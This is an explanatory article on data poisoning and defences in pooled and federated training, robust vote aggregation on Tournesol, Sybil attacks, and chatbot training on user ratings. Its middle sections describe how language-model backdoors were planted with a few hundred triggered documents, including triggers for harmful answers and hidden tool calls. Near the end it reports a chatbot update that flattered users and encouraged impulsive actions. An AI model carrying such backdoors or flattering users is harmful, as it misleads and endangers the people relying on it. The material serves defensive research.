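Auditing is harder under secure aggregation, where the server sees only sums of clients' updates. *FedAttr* (2026), a method for federated training of language models, estimates one client's update by averaging several sums that include the client and subtracting the average of several that don't. The other clients' updates cancel out only partly, so the estimate contains some noise. If two sums differ only by that client, subtracting one from the other recovers its update exactly. This gives the auditor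 the best possible evidence, but secure aggregation no longer protects that client's privacy.

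## One party's records in a pooled training set

When parties pool their records, whoever trains the model can inspect each record directly instead of inferring a client's contribution from sums. In theory, a dishonest party can also do less damage with false records than a federated client can with false updates. But the party still chooses what its records contain, and false records can look ordinary.

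### A false link between an attribute and a label

*Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Hayes and Ohrimenko, 2019) studies groups of up to about twenty parties, such as banks or hospitals, that train a model through a trusted service without seeing each other's records. The parties agree on the training code, and each sends the service its training records and a private validation set. The service trains a joint model on everyone's records and a local model on each party's own. A party receives the joint model only if it makes fewer errors on that party's validation data than the local model does.

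This release rule gives an attacker a reason to supply mostly useful data, because a joint model that performed badly would never be released to the other parties. The attacker also adds a false link between an attribute and a label. A bank might teach the joint model to associate a group of people with rejected mortgage applications. Its competitors would then turn these people away, and the bank might gain some of them as customers. To create the link, the bank takes ordinary records, sets the attribute to the chosen value and changes the label wherever it doesn't already match.

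Hayes and Ohrimenko divided each of three datasets equally among ten parties, one of which was the attacker. On the Adult dataset of personal records, the model predicted a person's level of education. On the Credit Card dataset, it predicted whether a customer would default. Each party had 2,000 records in each of these two tests. On News20, a collection of newsgroup posts on 20 topics, each party had 1,075 posts and the model predicted the topic. The table shows how often the joint model assigned the attacker's label to validation records that had the chosen attribute or word, as a percentage of those records averaged over 50 runs.

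| Dataset | False link | No contaminated records | 5% contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race "Black" and low education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit Card | Single men and default | 11% | 23% |
| News20 | The word "Computer" and baseball | 0% | 37% |
| News20 | The word "BMW" and baseball | 0% | 38% |

The joint model was still more accurate than a local one in every test, so the service would have released it. The 5% is a share of the whole training set, so the attacker had altered half of its own records. The Credit Card figures also include single men who did default, so not all of the 23% are mistakes.

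Simple checks caught some of these attacks. On the Adult data, a standard statistical test that compares attributes between parties flagged an attacker that had altered more than 5% of its own records, but not one that had altered 1%. It should therefore catch the Adult attack in the table. But it assumes that honest parties have similar data, and it doesn't work on text. Checking accuracy separately for each label exposed large attacks on the Adult data but was unreliable for small ones and for News20. Hayes and Ohrimenko also tried training without each party in turn and testing the model on the omitted party's records. This barely distinguished the attacker's records from an honest party's when contaminated records made up 1–8% of the training set.

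### Hiding which party a record came from

Their own defence uses a second model, which looks at the main model's output for a record and guesses which party supplied the record. The two models train together. The second tries to guess correctly, while the main model tries to predict the right label and also make the second model fail. If $L_f$ is the average log-probability that the main model gives to the correct label and $L_g$ the average log-probability that the second model gives to the correct party, training looks for

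$$\min_{\theta_f} \max_{\theta_g}\; \big( c\,L_g - L_f \big),$$

where $\theta_f$ and $\theta_g$ are the parameters of the two models. The constant $c$, which was 3 in the experiments, sets how much hiding the party matters compared with accuracy. If only one bank's records link single men to default, a main model that learned the link would predict more defaults for that bank's records, and the second model could use this to recognise them. The main model therefore has a reason to ignore the link. The operator doesn't need to know which party, attribute or label the attack involves.

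On all three datasets, the defence greatly weakened the false link, and the defended joint model was more accurate than both the undefended one and a local model. On the Adult data, the attack affected the defended model about as little as it affected a local model trained without contaminated records, whatever share the attacker contaminated. The defence still helped when the attacker spread its false records over seven of the ten parties. If every party's data contained the same false link, however, the link would not distinguish one party from another, so the defence would have no basis for removing it.

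An attacker can also avoid making its records recognisable. Suppose each of ten banks has 400 single men among its 2,000 customers, and a fifth of these men default. One bank marks all 400 of its single men as defaulters but leaves its customers' details unchanged. The main model predicts from those details alone, and this bank has the same mix of customers as the others, so the model's outputs will look the same for every bank, whatever link it has learned. The false labels raise the default rate for single men in the pooled data from 20% to 28%, and the second model can't detect this. Hayes and Ohrimenko prove that if the outputs reveal nothing about the party, they also reveal nothing about contamination that depends only on the party. The proof doesn't rule out this attack, because it concerns whether outputs reveal where a record came from, and here they don't.

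The defence can also remove real differences. Suppose 30% of patients at a specialist hospital have a disease, compared with 5% at a general hospital of the same size. An accurate model would predict the disease more often for the specialist hospital's patients, which would help the second model identify them. A model that completely hid which hospital a patient attended would have to predict the disease equally often at both, so it would be wrong about at least 12.5% of all patients. Hayes and Ohrimenko acknowledge that a model may not be able to be both accurate and independent of the party. An operator can compromise by lowering $c$.

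In their one test of this problem, they divided the Adult data by occupation among nine parties. The defence reduced how often a separate model could identify the party behind a training record from 64.2% to 19.3%, still above the 11.1% expected from guessing. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%, but they don't report accuracy for each occupation, so a larger loss for one group could have gone unnoticed.

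### A minimum effect for corrupted parties

In *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019) asked how much damage corrupted parties can do regardless of the training method or defence. In their model, $m$ parties send examples one after another, and an attacker picks $k$ of them at the start to control. The parameter $p$ limits how far a corrupted party can depart from honest behaviour. With $p = 1$, the attacker chooses all of that party's examples, while with $p = 0.1$, about nine tenths are still honest.

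Take any bad property of the finished model, such as misdiagnosing a particular patient, and let $\mu$ be the probability that honest training produces a model with that property. The theorem states that some group of $k$ parties can raise this probability to about

$$\mu^{\,1 - pk/m} .$$

If $\mu$ is 1%, fully corrupting five of ten parties raises it to at least 10%, and fully corrupting one raises it to at least 1.6%. If the five corrupted parties must keep half of their examples honest, it still rises to at least 3.2%.

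When a corrupted party is due to send an example, the attacker draws one from that party's honest distribution and simulates the rest of training. If the simulated model has the bad property, the attacker sends the example. Otherwise, it draws another and repeats the simulation. The party could have sent any of these examples honestly, and their labels are correct if honest labels are correct, so checking for mislabelled records wouldn't expose the attack.

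The formula follows from how much this selection favours bad outcomes. An attacker that could select every example would make each sequence of examples that leads to a bad outcome $1/\mu$ times as likely. If the attacker controls a randomly chosen share $q = pk/m$ of the examples, this factor is on average at least $(1/\mu)^q$. Multiplying it by the original probability $\mu$ gives $\mu^{1-q}$. The theorem guarantees only that some group of parties can do this much damage, because the calculation averages over random groups and at least one group must match or exceed the average.

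In general, the guarantee can't be any larger. Suppose four parties each send a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the model is bad exactly when all four send 1. Without an attack, the probability of a bad model is 1/16. A party that always sends 1 raises it to 1/8, which is exactly $(1/16)^{3/4}$. But the theorem doesn't limit what corrupted parties can achieve against a particular training method. If the model depended only on the first party's example, corrupting that party would give complete control of the model.

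The result also relies on assumptions that favour the attacker. The attacker must be able to draw examples from every party's honest distribution, and it must see each honest contribution, or at least its effect on the shared model, before choosing its next example. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend the first assumption by comparing it with cryptography, where researchers assume an attacker has everything that might leak. The second assumption doesn't hold for a sealed service like the one Hayes and Ohrimenko describe. If the model were bad whenever an odd number of the four parties sent 1, a party that couldn't see the other examples couldn't change the odds.

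The probability $\mu$ must also be above zero, because the attack can only make an existing risk more likely. The formula assumes that the parties' examples fully determine the model, so it doesn't contradict differential privacy's limit on one user's effect, because that limit relies on random noise from the server.

### The number of documents and their share

In this theorem, an attacker's guaranteed effect is smaller when it controls a smaller share of the parties. An attacker that controls one party in 1,000 is guaranteed only the ability to raise a 1% risk to about 1.005%. This is a minimum, and experiments with language models show that a tiny share of the data can sometimes have a large effect.

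Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter, so the largest of these saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half had either 600 million or two billion parameters and trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times.

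Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. The team added the trigger to 300 test prompts and measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

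With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a 22-fold drop in share that did not weaken the backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in other settings. The researchers taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to do the same, and between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80% whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Results were similar when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions after a trigger. The share had some effect when poisoned examples filled a large part of a training batch, but the researchers think a realistic attacker is unlikely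 to achieve that.

The extra clean text probably gives little protection because it doesn't contain the trigger. The attacker's documents are a tiny share of the dataset, but they are the model's only examples of what follows the trigger.

Honest records also include single men and posts that mention computers, and these contradict the false links that Hayes and Ohrimenko tested. An attacker therefore needs enough false records to compete with them. The number needed depends on how common the attribute is. In a dataset of 20,000 records, 200 false ones are 1%. If 10,000 honest records share the attribute, the false ones make up about 2% of the records with that attribute, but if only 200 do, they make up half.

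### Limits and later tests

Anthropic's summary of the study restricts the finding to simple backdoors that cause low-stakes behaviour. The largest model was small by current standards, and the team didn't show that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. When the researchers then trained the 6.9-billion-parameter model on examples of German questions answered in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender because the training directly opposed the hidden behaviour, and an operator who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples so precisely.

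Later work partly supports the finding but shows that 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) used 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model to test a backdoor that makes hidden calls to software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. But no run with fewer than 750 produced a working backdoor, even when poisoned examples were nearly half the data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) trained only a small add-on to a model and found a much lower threshold. The attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with ten poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 25, although there was only one run at each number.

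*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more complex behaviour in a four-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared on only 0.8% of prompts at the end of training, even with 32 attempts at each. With ten times that poisoning rate, it appeared on 20%. These results also come from single runs, and because the training set stayed the same size, they don't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share.

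| Source | Type of training | Too few poisoned examples | Number that had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | Fine-tuning of a small add-on | 10 | 25 |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, gibberish after a trigger | 100 | 250 |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, hidden tool calls | Fewer than 750 | About 1,000 in many runs |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Pretraining, complex behaviour | 50,000 | About 500,000, on 20% of prompts |

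The models and definitions of success differ, so the table can't show exactly how much harder one backdoor is than another. The number of examples needed also depends on training settings. In the GPT-3.5-turbo tests, changing only the learning rate raised it from 20 to 90.

### What a quota on records limits

An operator might respond by limiting how many records each party can supply. A quota set as a percentage of the dataset allows more records as the dataset grows. A limit of 0.001% of the tokens would allow each party about 71 poisoned documents of average length in the training data for the 600-million-parameter model in the study by Souly and colleagues, fewer than the 100 that failed. The same limit would allow about 1,550 for the 13-billion-parameter model, six times the number that succeeded.

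Limiting each party to a fixed number of documents avoids this problem, but the operator would have to know how many a backdoor needs. A quota of 100 would stop one party from planting the gibberish backdoor, but three parties working together could supply 300. It would also be too high for the small add-on, where 25 examples were enough. On the public web, it may be unclear who counts as one party, since a person can publish on many sites. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical pretraining dataset, which is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to backdoor their largest model.

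A quota works best against a false link when the attribute is common. Suppose ten banks may each supply 2,000 records and half of all honest customers have the attribute. The nine honest banks then have 9,000 records with the attribute, so an attacker that gives it to all of its own records would supply about 18% of all records with the attribute. If only 1% of honest customers have it, the honest banks have 180 such records, and the attacker could supply 92% of them all without exceeding its quota. In the experiments by Hayes and Ohrimenko, every party already had the same number of records, and the attacker needed to alter only half of its own to create a false link.

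A quota limits how much data a party contributes but not how much the model depends on that data. In private training, contribution bounding gives a guarantee only when combined with noise, and a quota alone adds no noise to hide a party's effect. Separate quotas for each attribute wouldn't help against a trigger phrase the operator doesn't know about. They would also discard irreplaceable records from an honest hospital that is the only one to treat a rare disease.

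## Tournesol's cap on each contributor's effect

Tournesol is a website where contributors compare online videos. Its algorithm learns scores from the comparisons and recommends videos based on those scores. A video's score may depend on only a few people, so Tournesol limits how far any one contributor can move it. This limit applies to the resulting score rather than to the number of records a person contributes.

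As *Tournesol* (2021) explains, contributors compare two videos on a quality criterion by moving a slider between 0 and 100. The software converts the slider's position into a number $r$ between $-1$ and 1, with the midpoint at 0. The platform's first algorithm, Licchavi, minimised a single loss function to find both individual scores, which describe one contributor's opinion of each video, and global scores, which combine the opinions of all verified contributors. Later versions calculate the two in separate steps.

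### Lipschitz resilience

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, developed the theory behind the limit. One of the team, Lê-Nguyên Hoang, is affiliated with the Tournesol association. Voting is sparse when each person scores only a small fraction of the items, as happens on any large video platform. Let $\theta$ stand for all the scores that contributors report, and $\theta_{-n}$ for the same scores without those of contributor $n$. A voting rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient if

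$$\big|\,\text{Vote}_a(\theta) - \text{Vote}_a(\theta_{-n})\,\big| \le L$$

for every contributor $n$, every video $a$ and all possible scores. Dropping one contributor then changes any video's score by at most $L$, and $F$ malicious contributors together can move it by at most $F \cdot L$. A contributor who replaces honest scores with false ones can move it by up to $2L$.

The mean and the median both fail this test because their sensitivity is infinite. For example, if two honest contributors give a video scores of 0 and 10, a third can place the median anywhere between them. A wider gap between the two scores would let the third contributor move the median further, with no limit.

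Having many contributors doesn't guarantee that one person can't move the median much. Suppose a thousand people give a video 0 and another thousand give it 10. Any number from 0 to 10 is then a median, and Allouah and colleagues choose the one closest to zero. If one more person gives the video 10, the median rises from 0 to 10. When votes are sparse, some videos also have no scores from honest people, so a single attacker's score is the median.

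A finite $L$ also determines how much noise would make a published score differentially private. However, the noise Allouah and colleagues propose only covers releasing one score, not every score a contributor can affect.

### The regularised median

The quadratically regularised median adds a penalty for moving away from zero. It returns the value of $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n |z - \theta_n| ,$$

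where the sum runs over everyone who scored the video. Without the first term, the formula gives an ordinary median.

Each contributor in effect pulls $z$ toward their own score with a force of 1, however far away that score is. The penalty pulls $z$ back toward zero with a force of $z/L$. In the running example, four people send 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.1. With $L = 0.1$, the penalty's force is $10z$, and it balances the four upward pulls at $z = 0.4$. If a fifth person sends 100, their upward pull raises the result from 0.4 to 0.5. If they send $-100$ instead, their downward pull lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3, so either score changes the result by exactly $L$.

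The proof for the general case uses the same idea. Removing a contributor changes the total pull at any point by at most 1. The penalty offsets a change of 1 once $z$ has moved by $L$. The other contributors can't push $z$ any further, because as $z$ rises, they can switch only from pulling up to pulling down. The new balance point therefore lies within $L$ of the old one.

The cap holds in this example, but the rule gives the video 0.4 even though the honest contributors agree on a score near 1. With so few contributors, the result depends more on how many people liked the video than on how much they liked it. If all four had sent 5, the result would still be 0.4. At $L = 0.1$, it takes ten people who all send 1 to bring the score to 1, and 50 who all send 5 to bring it to 5.

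Once a large enough group agrees, the regularised median can be much more stable than the cap requires. If 11 people send 1, one attacker can't move the score. If 20 people send 1, it takes 11 attackers to lower the score, and they lower it only to 0.9.

### A mean with a limit that grows

The Lipschitz-robustified mean reduces the pull toward zero as more people take part. For $n$ contributors, the calculation is as follows:

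1. Find the regularised median, using $L/4$ in place of $L$.
2. Move any score that lies further than $nL/4$ from this centre to the nearest end of that range.
3. Average the resulting scores.

The permitted range widens as contributors join, until it includes every honest score. Allouah and colleagues prove that the rule is $L$-Lipschitz resilient, and that the result equals the ordinary mean if all scores lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and at least $8\Delta/L$ people take part. The operator doesn't need to know $\Delta$ in advance, whereas norm clipping requires somebody to choose a limit.

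The table shows the results of both rules with $L = 0.1$. The larger honest groups repeat the same four scores, so their ordinary mean is always 1.025. One attacker, who sends 100, then joins each group.

| Honest contributors | Regularised median | Same, with attacker | Robustified mean | Same, with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.450 |
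| 16 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| 24 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.034 |
| 96 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.050 |

The theorem guarantees the exact mean once there are 96 contributors, but in this example 24 are enough. In the smallest groups, the robustified mean is even closer to zero than the regularised median. In large groups, the attacker's effect levels off near $L/4$, or 0.025 in this example, instead of disappearing. Averaging over more people dilutes the attacker's score, but the wider range lets that score be more extreme.

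### Putting different scales together

Contributors also use rating scales differently. One person may give every decent video a high score, while another saves high scores for exceptional ones. A simple correction is min-max normalisation, which rescales each person's scores so that their lowest becomes 0 and highest becomes 1. The rescaled scores can mislead when people have rated different videos.

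Suppose four videos have true scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4. Half the contributors rate only the first three, whose scores become 0, 0.5 and 1 after normalisation. The others rate only the last three, whose scores become 0, 0.33 and 1. The third video gets 1 from one group and 0.33 from the other, although nobody disagrees about it. Averaging gives the four videos 0, 0.25, 0.67 and 1. The gap between the last two is smaller than the gap between the second and third, when it should be twice as large.

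Allouah and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods fails in this way if the methods normalise each person's scores separately. In their example, video number $a$ has a true score of $a$, and each contributor rates videos 1 and 2 and one other. After normalisation, that other video has a score of 1, whether it is number 50 or 5,000. As the number of videos grows, the combined scores lose almost all correlation with the true ones.

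Their own method, Mehestan, adjusts each person's scale by comparing it with other people's. It has four steps:

1. It applies min-max normalisation to each contributor's scores.
2. It looks for pairs of videos that two contributors both rated, with neither giving the pair equal scores. The average ratio between the second person's gaps and the first person's gaps suggests how much to stretch the first person's scale. The robustified mean combines the suggestions from all comparable contributors.
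3. It uses the same approach to work out how far to shift each person's scores up or down.
4. It takes the regularised median of the adjusted scores for each video.

In the example, both groups rated the second and third videos, which are 0.5 apart on the first group's scale and 0.33 apart on the second's. Members of the first group get suggested scaling factors of 1 from their own group and 0.67 from the other, so Mehestan multiplies their scores by the mean, 0.83. It multiplies the second group's scores by 1.25, the mean of 1 and 1.5. The two videos are then 0.42 apart on both scales. After a shift of $-0.21$ for the first group and $+0.21$ for the second, the groups agree on every video they share, and the scores are $-0.21$, 0.21, 0.63 and 1.46. The last gap is twice as large as each of the others, as it should be. This result requires enough contributors for the robustified mean to equal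 the ordinary mean and for the regularised median to reach the agreed scores.

Adjusting people's scales to one another lets a malicious contributor try to compress an opponent's scale until the opponent appears almost indifferent between two videos. The robustified mean limits this attack. Because one person can now affect a score through the scales, the shifts and the final vote, Mehestan gives each of these aggregations a limit of $L/7$, which keeps that person's combined effect within $L$.

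### How many contributors agreement requires

A rule that gave every video zero would satisfy any cap, so Allouah and colleagues also require sparse unanimity. If all contributors have the same underlying preferences, the rule must recover them once enough people have scored each video, up to a change of scale. Mehestan does this when each video has more than

$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L} \left( \frac{\text{largest difference between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero difference}} \right)^2$$

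scores. For the four videos with true scores of 0, 1, 2 and 4, this is 1,280 scores per video at $L = 0.1$. Halving $L$ doubles the number. Fewer may be enough in practice, but few videos on a volunteer platform will come close to the guaranteed number. The theorem also assumes that every two contributors have at least two videos in common to which each gave different scores. On a site with thousands of videos, many pairs of people will have none in common.

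Nobody has shown whether every resilient rule, or only Mehestan, needs more participation as $L$ falls. Unanimity is also a weak requirement, since people often disagree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can guarantee sparse majority, their term for recovering any preference shared by a majority of sufficiently active contributors.

A vote on one video shows why this would be difficult. Suppose 51 people give it 1 and 50 give it $-1$. A rule that always returned the majority's score would return 1. If one person left the first group and another joined the second, the rule would have to return $-1$. These two changes would move the score by 2, so $L$ would have to be at least 1. With $L = 0.1$, the regularised median returns 0.1 before the changes and $-0.1$ after them. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because a rule only has to recover preferences up to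 scale, so it could return compressed scores whenever a vote was close. But the example suggests that a tight cap makes it hard for a narrow majority to get a clear result.

### Tests on simulated voters

Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. All honest voters shared the same true scores but reported them on different scales, and each rated only a random subset of the items. To make the selection uneven, half the voters never rated the best fifth of the items and the other half never rated the worst fifth. The team measured the correlation between each method's output and the true scores over 20 runs.

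The ordinary median failed to recover the true scores. Mehestan recovered them once voters rated enough items, but a median of min-max normalised scores did not, even with more ratings per voter. With very few ratings per voter, the min-max median did better than Mehestan, probably because Mehestan had too few comparable voters to set the scales. When a few items had extremely high or low true scores, min-max normalisation squeezed the other items' scores into a narrow range, and Mehestan's advantage was larger.

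In the attack tests, malicious voters all sent the same random scores for every item, while honest voters rated about 8% of the items. If 15 of the 150 voters were malicious, a typical item would have 15 false scores and about 11 honest ones. Mehestan with $L = 0.1$ resisted the attack better than the version with no limit, whose shared scales malicious voters could manipulate. Without an attack, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly.

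The results support the use of a limit, but the attackers gave random scores, which are much easier to withstand than scores chosen to compress an opponent's scale or promote one video. The honest voters also never disagreed about the true scores, so the tests don't show how Mehestan treats a minority.

Comparing all pairs of voters on all pairs of items takes a lot of computation. In the worst case, doubling both the voters and the items multiplies the work by 16. Allouah and colleagues suggest updating the scales only occasionally, assuming they change slowly.

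### From comparisons to public scores

Solidago, the pipeline that Tournesol uses, combines these methods with others. It first assigns each account a voting right, which is the account's weight. It then turns each contributor's comparisons into individual scores, puts the scores on a common scale with an adapted version of Mehestan, and combines them into a public score for each video.

A generalised Bradley–Terry model produces the individual scores. If a contributor's scores for two videos are $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$, the model assumes that the probability of a comparison $r$ is proportional to

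$$f(r)\, e^{\,r(\theta_a - \theta_b)} ,$$

where $f$ describes the answers this person would give if the two videos were equally good. The larger the difference between the scores, the more likely the model considers an answer strongly in favour of the better video. The algorithm chooses the most probable scores given the comparisons and a starting assumption that scores lie near zero.

*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that these scores are also Lipschitz resilient if comparisons have a bounded scale, as Tournesol's slider does. But here $L$ limits the effect of adding or changing one comparison, not the effect of one contributor, so someone who makes hundreds of comparisons can change their individual scores a great deal. The later steps, which count each person once however many comparisons they made, cap a contributor's effect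 on the public score.

Scores based on few comparisons are also uncertain. Allouah and colleagues describe a version of the regularised median that replaces each contributor's distance from $z$ with its average over the scores the contributor might have. The contributor then pulls only weakly when $z$ is a plausible score for them, and never with a force above 1, so the cap still holds.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to ratings of single items, which take less effort than comparisons. Its method, SCoRa, treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score the algorithm also learns. In simulations with a fixed budget for collecting judgments, mixing ratings and comparisons could give more accurate scores than using either alone, when the ranking of the best items mattered most and the comparisons concentrated on those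 items.

SCoRa's resilience result again counts single judgments. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest number of ratings and comparisons that someone would have to add, remove or change to turn dataset $D$ into $D'$. When the model learns a separate score for each item, without using descriptions of the items,

$$\lVert \theta^*(D) - \theta^*(D') \rVert \;\le\; 4\sigma^2 R\,\Delta ,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the list of learned scores, $R$ the largest size a rating or comparison can have, and $\sigma^2$ the larger of two variances that the model assumes before it sees any data, one for the scores and one for the imaginary item. If the values can be arbitrarily large, the bound is infinite. A smaller $\sigma^2$ improves the bound but pulls the scores toward zero, so honest contributors pay a similar price as they do under the regularised median.

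With $R = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, one judgment can move the scores by at most 0.04, but the bound for a person who submits 500 judgments is 20. If an operator pooled everybody's judgments in a single SCoRa model, this bound would not put a fixed limit on one person's effect, because it grows with the number of judgments they submit. Using SCoRa only to compute each person's own scores would avoid this problem, since a later vote can still cap each contributor's effect.

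### One person with many accounts

In the formula $F \cdot L$, $F is a number of accounts rather than people, because the algorithm has no information about who controls each account. With $L = 0.1$, a person with 50 accounts can move a score by up to 5. Lowering $L$ to 0.01 would reduce this to 0.5, but 100 honest people would then have to agree on a score of 1 before the regularised median returned it.

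Voting rights allow the operator to limit suspicious accounts more strictly than others. The general definition of Lipschitz resilience gives contributor $n$ a weight $w_n$ and requires

$$\big|\,\text{Vote}_a(w, \theta) - \text{Vote}_a(w', \theta)\,\big| \le L \sum_n |w_n - w'_n| .$$

An account with a voting right of 0.01 can therefore move a score by at most $0.01L$. In the regularised median, the account pulls with a force of 0.01 instead of 1. Fifty such accounts can together move the score by at most $0.5L$, half the limit for one account with full rights. An attacker's maximum effect depends on their total voting right, so adding accounts helps only if it increases that total.

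Solidago assigns an account voting rights according to how trusted the account is. Trust comes first from the account's email domain. An address from a university that gives each member one address is better evidence of a separate person than an address from a free service where anyone can open hundreds. Trust then spreads from trusted accounts to others that they vouch for. This is safe only if a group of fake accounts can't create trust by vouching for one another, and a real contributor who vouches for fake accounts can pass on only a limited amount of trust.

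Because of vouching, removing one contributor can also reduce other people's voting rights. If someone has a voting right of 0.8 and their vouching adds a total of 0.4 to other accounts, removing them could change a score by up to $1.2L$. The protection against fake accounts may also give less say to honest people who have neither a recognised email address nor a trusted acquaintance to vouch for them.

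Federated learning has the same problem, because an attacker can simulate clients instead of breaking into real phones. Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that free Android emulators can run many simulated phones on one computer. This challenges Shejwalkar and colleagues' estimate that attackers could afford to control only a tiny share of clients, which assumed that the operator had already kept fake clients out.

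MPAF is an attack designed for fake clients, which have no real training data and know only the models that the server sends them. The attacker chooses a bad model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters. In each round, every fake client receives the current model $w_t$ and sends

$$\lambda\,(w' - w_t) ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a large number. All the updates point toward the same bad model, so their effects add up over many rounds. Cao and Gong found that sending random noise, or reversing the previous round's change, did little damage against defences such as the trimmed mean. They suspect that those attacks push in different directions from round to round and partly cancel themselves out.

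On a dataset of purchases, adding 10% fake clients with MPAF reduced accuracy by 32% under the trimmed mean, although the server knew exactly how many fake clients were in each round. Such an attack can survive trimming because the rule also removes honest values. Suppose nine honest clients send the whole numbers from $-4$ to 4 for one parameter, and a fake client sends 100. The trimmed mean drops 100 and the honest $-4$, and the remaining values average 0.5 instead of the honest mean of 0. If this happens in every round, the model drifts steadily. MPAF also remained effective when the server clipped updates, since clipping shortens them without changing their direction.

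The experiment shows what fake clients could do if the server let them in. Google tries to keep them out of Gboard's training by checking for genuine software, but a smaller service that accepts anyone who registers would be easier to attack.

FoolsGold, a defence proposed in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), tries to identify fake clients from the updates they send. It assumes that clients working toward the same malicious goal send more similar updates than honest clients do, so the server compares the directions of every pair of clients' updates and gives less weight to clients whose updates closely resemble others'. It doesn't require an estimate of the number of fake clients, and the paper reports that it worked even when they outnumbered honest ones. It also did better than earlier defences when the attackers added noise to their updates or mixed false data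 with honest data.

FoolsGold should easily recognise MPAF's clients if they all send the same update, though an attacker could try to disguise them. A single malicious client has no similar partner, so FoolsGold has no basis for reducing its weight. FoolsGold also requires the server to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) criticises the computation needed to compare every pair of clients and the storage needed for their models, and adapts the idea to peer-to-peer training in a defence called SybilWall.

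A rule that treats similarity as evidence of fraud can also lower the weight of honest clients whose data are alike, such as two hospitals that serve the same town. The problem would be worse on Tournesol, because honest contributors who agree about a video submit similar scores, and the rule would weaken the consensus that the platform tries to find. Solidago avoids this by basing its trust scores on whether an account belongs to a separate person, not on whether that person agrees with others.

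## Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Unlike Tournesol's public scores, which assign weight by person, the usual methods for training a chatbot on human feedback assign weight by rating, so someone who rates a hundred answers has a hundred times the weight of someone who rates one. Training on a rating may also change how the chatbot answers different questions from other people.

### From ratings to a model

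Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually works as follows:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, or give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The operator fits a reward model to these ratings. It predicts how much people will like an answer.
3. The chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

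For comparisons, the reward model normally uses a simpler version of the Bradley–Terry model that Tournesol uses. If two answers have rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$, a rater picks the first with probability

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} .$$

The operator looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In the standard version, this calculation ignores who made which choice.

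Other methods train the chatbot on the ratings directly. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on how much more likely the chatbot has become to give it:

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot during training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the chatbot before it. Training increases this quantity for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses the same quantity but needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

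OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' votes helped change a commercial chatbot. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, and an update in April 2025 added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited such behaviour. No single user caused the problem, but everyone who used the updated model was exposed to it.

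### Why influence can exceed a share of the votes

Chatbot users choose their own questions. If a million people rate answers but only one asks about a certain small company, that person supplies every rating on that company, even though they supply only a tiny share of all ratings. Pooled records have the same weakness when an attribute is rare.

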